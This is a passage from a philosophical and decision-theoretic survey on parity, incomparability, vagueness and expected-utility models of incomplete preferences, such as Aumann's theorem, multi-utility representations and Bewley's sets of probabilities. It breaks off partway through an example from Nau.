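In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that parity is incompatible with any model that gives each option a range of numbers and calls one option better only if its whole range lies above the other's. One problem with such models shows up in the career example. Suppose that the musical career's range overlaps with those of both the legal career and the legal career with a raise. If the raise is an improvement, the better-paid legal career's range lies wholly above the original's. If the musical career is then improved slightly, so that its new range lies wholly above its old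 one, the new range must also lie wholly above that of the original legal career. So on such a model, a small improvement to the legal career can leave matters unsettled only if every improvement to the musical career, however small, makes it better than the original legal career. Hard cases don't seem lopsided in this way.

### Attempts to define parity

Chang explains parity in terms of evaluative differences. A bowl of lemon sorbet tastes better than a saucer of mud, so the difference between them favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. If someone enjoys the sorbet and a slice of apple pie in very different ways and neither tastes better, Chang holds that the two are on a par, because the difference between them is greater than zero but favours neither. Options are likely to be on a par when they have very different qualities but similar overall value,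 like an original but undeveloped essay and a solid but derivative one that both earn a B.

Chang once compared a difference that favours neither item to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles in either direction. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance is not something one city has more of than another. Distance might reflect a property that cities have in different degrees, such as how far north they are, but then the difference favours one of them. If the difference is one of quality, and we can rank things by quantity only when their quality is the same, parity looks the same as incomparability. In an example from *Hard Choices* that helps answer the objection about quality, a thimbleful of sorbet is less enjoyable overall than a generous slice of pie, although the two pleasures differ in quality.

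Carlson offers a definition that uses only the relation "better than". He calls C *almost better* than B if C is not better than B, but either everything better than C is better than B or everything worse than B is worse than C. Then A and B are on a par if neither is better than the other and there is some C that meets one of two conditions:

- C is better than one of them and almost better than the other.
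- C is worse than one of them, and the other is almost better than C.

Suppose that adding $20,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't make the legal career better than the musical one, but any further improvement would. The legal career with the extra $20,000 is better than the original legal career and almost better than the musical career. So the original legal career and the musical career are on a par. Two equally good options can't meet Carlson's conditions, because whatever is better than one is better than the other.

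On this definition, parity has the logical properties Chang wants. It is symmetric, nothing is on a par with itself, and it is not transitive. Pie with whipped cream may be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, although pie with cream is better than plain pie. But someone who believes in incomparability could accept the example and say that the careers are incomparable until the extra salary exceeds $20,000. To rule this out, Carlson needs a strengthened version of the chaining argument. He concedes that if the argument is invalid, the case for parity may be considerably weaker. So his definition makes parity precise but gives no new reason to believe in it.

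Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of preferences. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first to the second and also permissible to prefer the second to the first. *Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) describes the model behind this definition. The model represents fitting attitudes by a set of permissible preference orderings. These orderings may have gaps, so there are four possible attitudes to a pair: preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference, and a gap. Each attitude is either permissible or not, which gives 16 combinations, but at least one attitude must be permissible, so 15 remain.

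| Permissible attitudes to X and Y | Value relation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Only preferring X | X is better | 1 |
| Only preferring Y | Y is better | 1 |
| Only indifference | Equally good | 1 |
| Only a preferential gap | Incomparable | 1 |
| Preferring X and preferring Y, with or without the other two | On a par | 4 |
| Any other combination | No standard name | 7 |

One of the unnamed combinations permits preferring X or being indifferent, but not preferring Y. If Rabinowicz is right, the standard list is missing many relations, and it was a mistake to look for only one.

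Gustafsson objects that Rabinowicz's account breaks a principle of symmetry between value and preference, which requires every value relation to have a corresponding preference relation (*Value and Preference Relations*, 2016). Preference corresponds to "better" and indifference to "equally good", but on Rabinowicz's account no single attitude corresponds to parity. Gustafsson proposes that two options are on a par if and only if one is required to hold them in "preferential parity", a distinct attitude. His objection depends on the symmetry principle, and if value relations are facts about which preferences are permissible, it isn't clear why each of them should have a matching preference.

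The two definitions have different consequences for completeness. Rabinowicz's definition allows an agent to have complete preferences over options that are on a par, since it is permissible to prefer either one. Only incomparable options require a preferential gap. On Gustafsson's definition, an agent makes a mistake if it prefers one of two options on a par or is indifferent between them. So even if parity is common, that alone doesn't show that a rational agent must have preferential gaps.

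Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, presses another objection to Rabinowicz's account. If preferring one option involves judging it better, then the account permits an agent to judge one option better than another when the two are only on a par. Rossi finds none of Rabinowicz's three replies convincing. The objection is weaker if preferring an option just means favouring it more strongly, as Rabinowicz came to think, because someone can favour their home town over another without thinking it the better place.

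### Choosing between options on a par

Chang cares about the difference between parity and incomparability because she thinks that nobody can choose rationally between incomparable options. Raz, as we saw, leaves such choices to the will. Chang considers someone who wants the pear when choosing between a pear and a banana. If this desire is relevant, it should have counted when the person compared the fruits, and bringing it in afterwards counts it twice. If it is not relevant, bringing it in changes the question. She concludes that people can only "plump" for one of two incomparable options, which means selecting it without being guided by reason. This differs from picking between equally good options, where people can at least use reason to establish that the options are equally good.

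Boot replies that parity leaves the choice as unjustified as incomparability does. In both cases reason permits either option and requires neither, although the choice may matter a great deal. Boot compares relabelling incomparability as parity to giving a new explanation of an untreatable disease, which doesn't cure it. One answer, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, is that "rationally permissible" has three senses and that, once we separate them, parity has a practical role that incomparability cannot have.

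Chang's fuller answer is hybrid voluntarism, a theory of where reasons come from. Some reasons are *given*, which means they come from outside the will, from facts about value or from what would satisfy our desires. Others are *will-based*, which means a person creates them by committing to something. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, the person can commit to a feature of one option and so gain a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Another person with the same given reasons might commit to the financial security of law. Chang thinks people make themselves who they are through such commitments.

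Chang argues that if no reasons came from the will, rational agency would be passive, because people could only discover their reasons and obey them. But if all reasons came from the will, people could give themselves reasons to murder, so she lets given reasons limit what a commitment can do. She also allows people to drift into an option without committing to it, as when someone becomes a lawyer because it is the easiest path or would please their parents. Drifting is rational too, since it goes against none of the person's given reasons.

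Chang's account of the will differs from Raz's, although Boot sees nothing new in it. For Raz, the will settles a choice that reasons leave open, while for Chang it changes what a person has most reason to do. But it is unclear why this power should depend on parity. If a commitment can add a reason when the given reasons are on a par, it could presumably also do so when they are incomparable, unless we already accept that incomparable options fall outside the scope of practical reason. Chang's theory also lets the same fact count twice. The excitement of philosophy, for example, is first a given reason and then a will-based one. She allows this because she distinguishes reasons by their source as well as their content, but someone who distinguishes them by content alone could accuse her of the double counting that she finds in Raz.

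The theory is less useful to groups. Boot points out that a society choosing between economic growth and the environment often has no collective will, so it cannot easily commit to one of them. Even for individuals, a commitment doesn't settle later choices. Chang contrasts commitment with resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to an earlier plan and can thereby avoid money pumps. People can withdraw a commitment a moment after making it, so commitment alone will not stop someone from making a series of swaps that leaves them with a worse legal career.

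## The reply that hard comparisons are vague or unknown

Raz and Chang agree that neither the legal nor the musical career is better and that the two are not equally good. Their critics doubt that we know this. If "better" is vague, or if we can't find out how the careers compare, we don't need incomparability or parity to explain hard cases.

### Vague comparisons

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and others remain borderline even after we count every hair. Comparative words can be vague too. Flanigan and Halstead (2018) ask whether St Paul's Cathedral is more impressive than the Eiffel Tower. They think that someone who knew everything about both and fully understood "impressive" might still be unable to answer.

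Most philosophers who explain hard cases by vagueness have relied on supervaluationism. A sharpening is an admissible way of making a vague word precise, such as drawing the line for "bald" at a particular number of hairs. Sharpenings must agree with the clear cases and respect logical connections, so none of them makes "better than" intransitive. A sentence is true if true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. "He is bald or he is not bald" is therefore true of a borderline man, although neither half is true.

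Suppose that each sharpening of "better career" fixes a legal salary at which the two careers would be equally good, and that the admissible figures run from $80,000 to $120,000. The original legal career pays $100,000, and the improved one pays $101,000. The small-improvement argument needs three claims:

- The improved legal career is better than the original. This is true on every sharpening.
- Neither the original legal career nor the musical career is better than the other. This is true only if the figure is exactly $100,000.
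- The improved legal career is not better than the musical one. This is true if the figure is at least $101,000, and false if it is lower.

The second and third claims are therefore neither true nor false. No sharpening makes them both true, so it is false that all three claims hold. But every sharpening makes the legal career better than, worse than, or as good as the musical one, so it is true that one of the three standard relations holds. Espinoza (2008) concluded in *The small improvement argument* that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

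The premises may seem true because of how people talk about borderline cases. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, point out that people will say of a borderline bald man that he isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, meaning that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Someone who says that neither career is better may likewise mean that neither is definitely better, which is compatible with completeness. Dorr and colleagues also note that philosophers often hedge when they describe hard cases. Parfit, for example, wrote that we "might claim" that neither of two things is better.

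Flanigan and Halstead word the premises slightly differently, as "it is not true that the improved career is better", and so on. On supervaluationism, these premises are true, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true. The argument then shows that none of the three relations truly holds, even though it is true that one of them holds. Flanigan and Halstead conclude that it is ambiguous whether supervaluationism makes the careers comparable.

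Chang's contrast between borderline baldness and hard cases is also an objection to this view. Even after we stipulate that law is the better career, we still want to know whether it really is better.

Dorr and colleagues reply with a series of careers that alternates between two professions and improves gradually from terrible to excellent. Each career seems neither better nor worse than the next, so we are inclined to deny that any good career in the series comes right after one that isn't good. But together these denials imply that if the excellent career is good, so is the terrible one. "Good career" must therefore be vague, yet it seems we couldn't settle where good careers begin by picking a point at random. If they are right, a question can remain open after a stipulation even when vagueness is its source. Chang would presumably disagree about the example, since she thinks that where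 we draw the line between good lives and others is arbitrary.

### Broome's collapsing principle

So far, vagueness is only a rival explanation of hard cases. The philosopher John Broome argued for something stronger, that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument depends on the collapsing principle, which he intended to hold for every comparative "more F than". For any x and y, if

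- "y is more F than x" is false, and
- "x is more F than y" is not false,

then "x is more F than y" is true. The idea is that if x has any advantage over y in how the comparison stands, that is enough to make x more F.

Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, illustrates the argument with a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs that pay between $10,000 and $1 million a year. The philosophy job is clearly better than the worst-paid banking job and clearly worse than the best-paid one. Suppose that the jobs in the middle are incomparable with the philosophy job in Raz's sense, so that it is false that either is better, and that this middle zone has vague edges. With some salaries filled in, the series might look like this:

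| Banking salary | "The banking job is better" | "The philosophy job is better" |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | False | True |
| $60,000 | False | Neither true nor false |
| $100,000 | False | False |
| $150,000 | Neither true nor false | False |
| $1 million | True | False |

Broome's argument then runs:

1. It is unsettled whether the $150,000 job lies inside the zone or above it, so "the banking job is better" is neither true nor false.
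2. Inside the zone or above it, the philosophy job is not better, so "the philosophy job is better" is false.
3. By the collapsing principle, "the banking job is better" is true, which contradicts step 1.
4. The same reasoning applies to the $60,000 job at the lower edge.
5. So if there is a zone of incomparability, its edges are perfectly sharp.
6. It is implausible that the edges are perfectly sharp, so there is no such zone.

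Broome concludes that all the jobs in the middle are borderline cases. The argument applies equally to parity, since Chang also holds that when two options are on a par, it is false that either is better.

Philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. Erik Carlson gave the first in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). In his example, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome answered that the principle rules out this kind of indeterminacy, and that Carlson had only assumed it is possible. Cristian Constantinescu proposed restricting the principle to cases where it is settled which properties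 are relevant.

Elson's counterexample avoids both replies. He calls one set of men "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B contains ten tall men and an eleventh who is borderline tall, and set C contains eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, and it is indeterminate whether B is settaller than A. The collapsing principle implies that B is settaller than A, so the eleventh man in B is tall. But the principle also implies that C is settaller than B, so he is not tall. A defender of the principle could escape the contradiction by denying that there are borderline cases, but then hard cases couldn't be borderline cases either.

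Gustafsson's example has a similar structure. Two cavaliers differ only in that one is definitely not bald and the other is borderline bald. If not being bald helps make someone a good cavalier, the borderline bald man is definitely not the better cavalier, but it is indeterminate whether the other man is better.

Broome now accepts one of Elson's counterexamples, about a traveller who prefers large countries to others but otherwise doesn't care about size. However, he considers it highly contrived and thinks the collapsing principle may well hold in ordinary cases. This defence is harder to maintain against an example from Dorr and colleagues, because comparisons of weight aren't contrived. Someone is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet settled whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is definitely no lighter than the original bronze and definitely no heavier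 than the original bronze and the crown together. If we apply the principle twice, the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the bronze and crown together. It would then have to include only some of the crown, which is clearly false.

In *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013), Carlson discusses a weaker version of the principle, which concludes only that x is at least as F as y. Elson's example doesn't refute this version, because B definitely contains at least as many tall men as A. It would still rule out incomparability with vague edges, since the $150,000 job would have to be definitely at least as good as the philosophy job. Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz defend the weaker version, but Carlson and Broome think there is little reason to believe it once we give up the original.

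Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, adds vagueness to a model that already allows for incommensurability. In his account, value relations depend on which preference orderings are permissible. Suppose that every clearly permissible ordering ranks the $150,000 banking job above the philosophy job, and that it is unsettled whether an ordering that reverses them is also permissible. Then it is unsettled whether the banking job is better or the two are on a par, but the philosophy job is definitely not better. The collapsing principle forbids this pattern, yet it seems coherent.

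Broome's argument therefore doesn't rule out incomparability, but the vagueness view doesn't depend on that argument. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* argues, without using the collapsing principle, that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard cases. The view is also simpler, because everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague. If vagueness can explain hard cases, we don't need to posit something more mysterious, such as incomparability.

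Broome also argues that vagueness better explains the effect of a raise. Suppose the lawyer's salary rises from $90,000 to $110,000. If the comparison is vague, the legal career becomes better than the musical one on more and more sharpenings, so the case for it grows steadily. If the careers are incomparable across that range, it remains false that either is better, and the raise seems to make no difference to how they compare. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, because a defender of incomparability could account for the difference in another way.

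The other argument concerns someone who swaps the improved legal career for the musical career, and then swaps the musical career for the original legal career. On every sharpening, either the improved legal career is better than the musical one, or the musical career is better than the original legal one. So one of the two swaps was definitely a mistake, although there may be no answer to which one. Broome thinks this verdict is right. Chang thinks the person may have done nothing wrong, because hard choices are where people are free to change direction in life, even if they end up somewhat worse off.

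### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

On another view, hard cases are hard because we don't know how the options compare. Donald Regan thought that an agent in such a case should be uncertain about the comparison. He argued from the requirements of practical reason that any two things are comparable in the philosopher G. E. Moore's sense of "good".

We are often ignorant in this way about ordinary comparisons. If one of two carrots is in a locked safe, we can't tell which is longer, but both have definite lengths. But hard cases seem to remain hard even when we have all the relevant information. Flanigan and Halstead explain this with epistemicism, the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot know. On this view, as a man loses hair, "he is bald" becomes true at a precise point, and no investigation could tell us where it is.

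They assume that hard cases are borderline cases and that epistemicism is true, and argue that the options are then comparable. This doesn't follow immediately, because there could be a zone of incomparability with sharp but unknowable edges, so they give two arguments against such a zone.

The first argument is about equality. Suppose we compare a musician, Kate, with progressively more creative versions of a painter, Francis. If one version is exactly as creative as Kate, every version above it is more creative than she is and every version below it is less creative, so none is incomparable with her. If no version in the range of hard comparisons is exactly as creative as Kate, then "equally creative" has no borderline cases there, and we should be able to say confidently that the two are not equally creative. Flanigan and Halstead think we can't. But supporters of the small-improvement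 argument believe they can establish that the two are not equally creative, so this argument is unlikely to persuade them.

The second argument relies on the principle that if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. Flanigan and Halstead call this the monadic-dyadic principle. If epistemicism is true, there is a sharp threshold for being creative. Suppose that Elton is just above it and Freddie just below it, and that their creative talents are very different. Elton is then more creative than Freddie, although the comparison looks like a typical hard case. So the two are neither incomparable nor on a par. Flanigan and Halstead conclude that parity is impossible if epistemicism is true. This argument doesn't assume that hard cases are borderline cases of "more creative".

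That conclusion goes further than the principle, which ranks pairs on opposite sides of the threshold but not two people who are both creative. To extend the result, Flanigan and Halstead argue that since Elton is only slightly more creative than Freddie, some small improvement would make Freddie exactly as creative as Elton, and two people who are exactly equal are not on a par. Chang could deny this, because once Freddie improves enough to cross the threshold, the principle no longer ranks him against Elton, and they might be on a par. She would still have to accept the awkward result that an unknowable threshold makes some pairs comparable in the standard way while very similar pairs are on a par.

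The principle may also have exceptions. Gustafsson has defended a theory on which some lives are "blank", meaning neither good, bad nor neutral for the person living them, and some good lives are not better than blank ones. Flanigan and Halstead reply that this theory is controversial and that the principle could still hold for other things, such as experiences.

Many people find unknowable sharp boundaries hard to believe. Flanigan and Halstead respond that the rival accounts have sharp boundaries too. Broome's early view implies an exact point at which "Francis is more creative than Kate" changes from neither true nor false to true, and Chang's implies an exact point at which parity ends and "better" begins. These points seem just as hard to find. Supervaluationists have theories on which it is vague which cases are borderline, but Flanigan and Halstead note that nobody had yet applied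 them to comparability.

### The linguistic case for universal comparability

Dorr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without epistemicism. They defend the principle that, for every comparative expression in natural language, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one is at least as F as the other. (The condition excludes things to which F doesn't apply, such as the square root of two when F is "tall".) They do assume that "P or not P" always holds, even when P is vague.

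Their first argument is from inferences that sound valid. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, then Kyle's seems to be at least as good. Both inferences would fail if the papers were incomparable. An opponent might say that we presuppose comparability whenever we compare two things. But if a teacher said that Taylor will only get an A− even if her paper is as good as Kyle's, nobody would object that the teacher has assumed the papers are comparable.

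The second argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which is essentially the monadic-dyadic principle. By this principle, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. The argument applies it to a series of musical careers, each paying $10 more than the last. According to the small-improvement argument, for any two neighbours in the series there should be some legal career that is incomparable with both. Somewhere in the series, a career that is not good comes just before one that is. A legal career that is good is better than the first of these, and one that is not good is worse than the second, so no legal career is incomparable with both.

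Someone who believes in incomparability could say that two careers are never incomparable when they fall on opposite sides of the line between good careers and the rest. But the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so there would have to be many such lines, and careers could be incomparable only within the narrow bands between them. This would be strange, since weighing salary against artistic satisfaction is equally difficult on both sides of each line.

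This second argument seems stronger than the first, because Strong Monotonicity is plausible to people who have no view about comparability. Opponents of the argument can still reject Strong Monotonicity for "good", as Gustafsson does. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) also replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use comparability to derive further controversial conclusions, and acknowledge that some readers will take these as reasons to reject comparability.

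It is less clear what the argument shows about the completeness axiom. The principle covers verbs as well as adjectives, so if an agent likes both careers to some degree, it must like one at least as much as the other. But Dorr and colleagues allow that people can stipulate a relation that breaks the principle. Logicians, for example, sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", although in many pairs of propositions neither entails the other. Decision theorists can also define preference as a disposition to rank options. Whatever the logic of "more" and "as much as", someone can build a program that ranks some pairs of options and not others, though it may be misleading to describe what the program does in terms of how much it likes the options.

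### Averaging over rankings

If comparisons are hard only because the agent doesn't know which option is better, it can treat them like other uncertainties. Suppose it gives 60% probability to a ranking that values the legal career at 10 and the musical career at 8, and 40% to one that values them at 5 and 9. The legal career has an average value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, and the musical career 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4, so the agent prefers the musical career. If it does this for every option, its preferences are complete even though it doesn't know which ranking is right. A small raise for the lawyer may not change its choice, but only because it already preferred the musical career.

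The calculation requires the two rankings to share a scale. Dividing the second ranking's numbers by ten doesn't change how it orders the careers and all lotteries between them, but the averages become 6.2 for law and 5.16 for music, which reverses the agent's preference. An agent that can't compare the scales may have a preferential gap even though it is certain that one of the rankings is correct. Epistemicism doesn't remove this problem. It implies that there is a correct ranking to assign probabilities to, but the agent could never find out which one it is.

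If hard cases are vague and supervaluationism is right, no sharpening is uniquely correct, so a weight of 60% on one sharpening would not estimate anything. The agent could still adopt some weights, and its preferences would then be complete, but only because it had decided how to complete them. If it doesn't adopt any, and prefers one career to another only when it is true that the first is better, it will have a preferential gap between the musical career and each of the two legal careers. Every sharpening ranks all three careers, but the agent's preferences don't match any of these rankings.

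## Formal models of incomplete preferences

An agent that prefers one career to another only when every admissible ranking agrees has incomplete preferences, but they are still orderly enough for a mathematical theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern anticipated such a theory when they suggested, without working out the details, that a list of numbers could replace the single utility of each option. They also called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) report in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

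### Aumann's one-way theorem

Aumann published the first systematic theory of expected utility without completeness in 1962. He pointed out that a person may prefer not to decide when a choice is so hypothetical that they will never face it, or too complex for intuition. In his example about cocoa, coffee and tea, a person is unwilling to name an exact break-even chance of coffee, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires them to.

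He kept transitivity and independence. He also assumed that every option is at least as preferred as itself, which no longer follows once we drop completeness. His continuity axiom was weak: if the agent prefers XpY to Z for every chance p above zero, however small, then it does not prefer Z to Y. For a finite set of outcomes, these assumptions guarantee that there is a utility function with two properties:

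- If the agent prefers X to Y, then X has a higher expected utility than Y.
- If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, then they have the same expected utility.

Both implications also hold in reverse if the agent's preferences are complete, but may not if they are incomplete. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore have a preferential gap between X and Y even though X has a higher expected utility.

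Suppose an agent has two ways of valuing a career as a whole. The utility function u₁ gives most weight to financial security, and u₂ gives most weight to artistic expression. A is the legal career, A+ is the legal career with a raise, and B is the musical career.

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| A+ | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 10 |

The agent prefers one career to another if the first scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. So the agent prefers A+ to A, but has a gap between B and each legal career.

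The average of the two functions is 6 for A, 6.5 for A+ and 6 for B. It has both of Aumann's properties, because whenever the agent prefers one career to another, the preferred career has the higher average. But it also puts A+ above B, and the agent has no such preference. If we instead give u₂ three-quarters of the weight, A+ scores 4.5 and B scores 8. This function also has both properties, but it puts B above A+.

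According to Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, the main merit of Aumann's result is that an agent that maximises a function of this kind never picks an option when it prefers another available one. So an agent with gaps in its preferences can always choose as some expected-utility maximiser would, without going against any preference it has. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to use the same function every time, and we can't work out from one such function where the gaps are. For example, the simple average gives A and B the same value, just as it would if the agent were indifferent between them.

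In 1964 Aumann published a correction to his paper because one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference ordering, as two do in the career example, or if we assume a stronger form of continuity.

### The multi-utility theorem

To represent the agent's gaps as well as its preferences, we have to keep both functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that this approach works in general. Preferences have a multi-utility representation if there is a set of utility functions such that, for all lotteries X and Y:

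The agent weakly prefers X to Y (X ≿ Y) if and only if X's expected utility is at least Y's under every utility function in the set.

In the example, u₁ is higher for A+ than for B (10.5 to 2), and u₂ is higher for B than for A+ (10 to 2.5), so neither is at least as preferred as the other. If a raise adds the same amount to both of the legal career's scores, the two careers become ranked only when that amount reaches 8, which gives the legal career scores of 18 and 10. A small improvement to the musical career, to scores of 2.5 and 10.5, also leaves it unranked against A.

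This symmetry distinguishes the model from the ones Chang criticised, which give each option a range of numbers. Such a model would contain only the information that A's scores run from 2 to 10 and A+'s from 2.5 to 10.5. Because these ranges overlap, the model could not rank A+ above A. The multi-utility model ranks A+ above A because it compares the careers on each function separately.

The representation also doesn't require a common scale. Multiplying all the u₂ scores by a hundred changes the averages but not the agent's preferences, because u₂ still ranks the options in the same order. An agent that can't compare the scales of two rankings, and so can't average them, can still have preferences wherever the rankings agree.

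The theorem states that preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity axiom if and only if a set of utility functions represents them. The continuity axiom, which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, requires that if X ≿ Y holds for every pair in a sequence of pairs of lotteries, and the sequence approaches a limit, then X ≿ Y also holds for the pair at the limit.

The original continuity axiom can fail. Let X score (6, 5), Y score (5, 5) and Z score (4, 4). The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But every mixture of X and Z with some chance of Z scores less than 5 on u₂, so the agent doesn't prefer any such mixture to Y. We could avoid this case by requiring a preferred option to score strictly higher on every function, since the agent would then not prefer X to Y. Evren develops a theory of this kind. The two definitions differ only when some function in the set gives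 both options the same score.

Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, we can add the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set without changing the preferences it represents, because an option that scores at least as high as another on both functions also does so on their average. Dubra and colleagues proved that the set is unique apart from changes of this kind.

The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, showed that it holds for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes each if all the outcomes can be put in a list, even an infinite one. If there are too many outcomes to list, as when any real number could be a prize, some preferences satisfy the axioms but have no multi-utility representation. McCarthy and colleagues found the same boundary in a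 more abstract setting. This problem doesn't arise for an agent that distinguishes only finitely many outcomes.

Leonetti interprets the functions in several ways. They may represent tastes the agent thinks it might have in the future, the members of a group that ranks one policy above another only when nobody objects, or criteria such as the price, safety and style of a car.

On another interpretation, the gaps are in our knowledge of the agent's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an analyst who knows only that someone prefers an option with scores of (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one with (0, 4, 0). If the analyst assumes that a criterion on which two options score the same doesn't affect their comparison, they can infer that the person prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but not how the person ranks (1, 1, 1) and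 (0, 2, 2). The person's preferences may still be complete. So the fact that a multi-utility model fits everything we know about an agent doesn't by itself show that the agent has preferential gaps.

An agent's preferences can also have gaps without satisfying the other axioms. A simplified rule from Cailloux and Destercke ranks one option at least as high as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and is not worse by 2 or more on any. This rule leaves (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) unranked, because the second option is better on two criteria but worse by 2 on the third. It also ranks (1, 0, 0.5) above (0.5, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) above (0, 0.5, 1), and (0, 0.5, 1) above (1, 0, 0.5). No set of utility functions can represent this cycle. The multi-utility model is orderly because it assumes transitivity and independence, and giving up completeness doesn't guarantee either.

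### Bewley's sets of probabilities

The agent in the career example knows what each career involves but has two ways of valuing it. The economist Truman Bewley modelled an agent that has settled values but is unsure of the probabilities. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, which first appeared in 1986, he wanted to make precise the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

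Bewley's agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. It ranks X at least as high as Y if X has at least as high an expected utility on every distribution in the set. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) gives this condition in symbols, where P is the set of distributions and E_p is the expectation on distribution p:

X ≿ Y if and only if min over p in P of {E_p[u(X)] − E_p[u(Y)]} ≥ 0.

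Suppose the agent thinks the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet adds 1 to the agent's utility if it rains and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. At a probability of 0.4, the expected utility of the bet is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, and at 0.6 it is 0.2. Not betting is worth 0 whatever the probability, so the agent has a preferential gap between betting and not betting.

If we sweeten the bet by adding 0.1 to both payoffs, it is worth between −0.1 and 0.3, and the gap remains. If we add 0.25, the bet is worth between 0.05 and 0.45, and the agent prefers it. The more uncertain the agent is, the larger the improvement it needs before it prefers the bet. If the probability of rain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the original bet is worth between −0.8 and 0.8, and adding 0.25 isn't enough to make the agent prefer it.

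The mathematics resembles that of the career example, with probability distributions in place of utility functions. But Bewley's agent has a single utility function, so it can rank any two outcomes it would get for certain. If it knew exactly what its life would be like as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, it would prefer one or be indifferent between them. Raz and Chang think that a hard case can remain hard even when we know all the relevant facts. Modelling that kind of case requires more than one utility function.

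The size of a gap in Bewley's model can also be interpreted as a range of prices. If a ticket pays 1 when it rains, Bewley's agent prefers to buy it at any price below 0.4 and to sell it at any price above 0.6, and has no preference about trading at prices in between. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, by contrast, treated the expected value of a gamble as the single price a person considers fair. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, describe later work in which researchers drop the assumption of a single fair price and ask only which gambles a person would accept. They show that this theory of acceptable gambles is mathematically equivalent to the theory of incomplete preferences, although the two were developed separately.

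An agent with a set of probabilities can keep completeness if it uses a rule that violates one of the other axioms. The table applies three rules to the bet on rain with 0.1 added.

| The agent ranks X at least as high as Y if | Sweetened bet or no bet? | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|
| X does at least as well on every probability (Bewley) | Preferential gap | Completeness |
| X does at least as well on some probability (Lehrer and Teper) | Indifferent | Transitivity |
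| X's worst expected utility is at least as high as Y's (Gilboa and Schmeidler) | Prefers no bet | Independence |

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* contrasts Bewley's rule with one from Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper. Under Lehrer and Teper's rule, the agent is indifferent between not betting and each version of the bet, but prefers the sweetened version to the original. Keeping completeness and rejecting transitivity in the small-improvement argument produces the same pattern.

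Under Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule, the agent is indifferent between the original bet on rain and the opposite bet, since each is worth −0.2 at worst. But a fair coin toss between the two bets is worth 0 whatever the probability of rain, so the agent prefers the toss to either bet. This violates independence, which requires indifference between the toss and either bet. The agent's uncertainty about rain is the same under all three rules, so this alone doesn't show that its preferences are incomplete.

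### Uncertain probabilities and values together

An agent may be unsure about both probabilities and values. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that a set of probabilities can reflect a lack of confidence in one's beliefs. A set of utility functions can reflect a lack of confidence in one's tastes, perhaps because one hasn't had time to think them through. (If further thought would settle how two options compare, the agent doesn't have a preferential gap between them in Gustafsson's sense.) The two models seem easy to combine. We could give the agent a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function, and let it prefer X to Y when X has higher expected utility under every pair.

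This does give the agent transitive preferences that satisfy independence. The difficulty, which Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, examines, is in recovering the agent's beliefs and values from those preferences. One of his examples, from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, has two states, which we can call rain and sun. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The agent has two pairs:

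- Rain has a probability of 0.1, and a middling outcome has a utility of 0.1.
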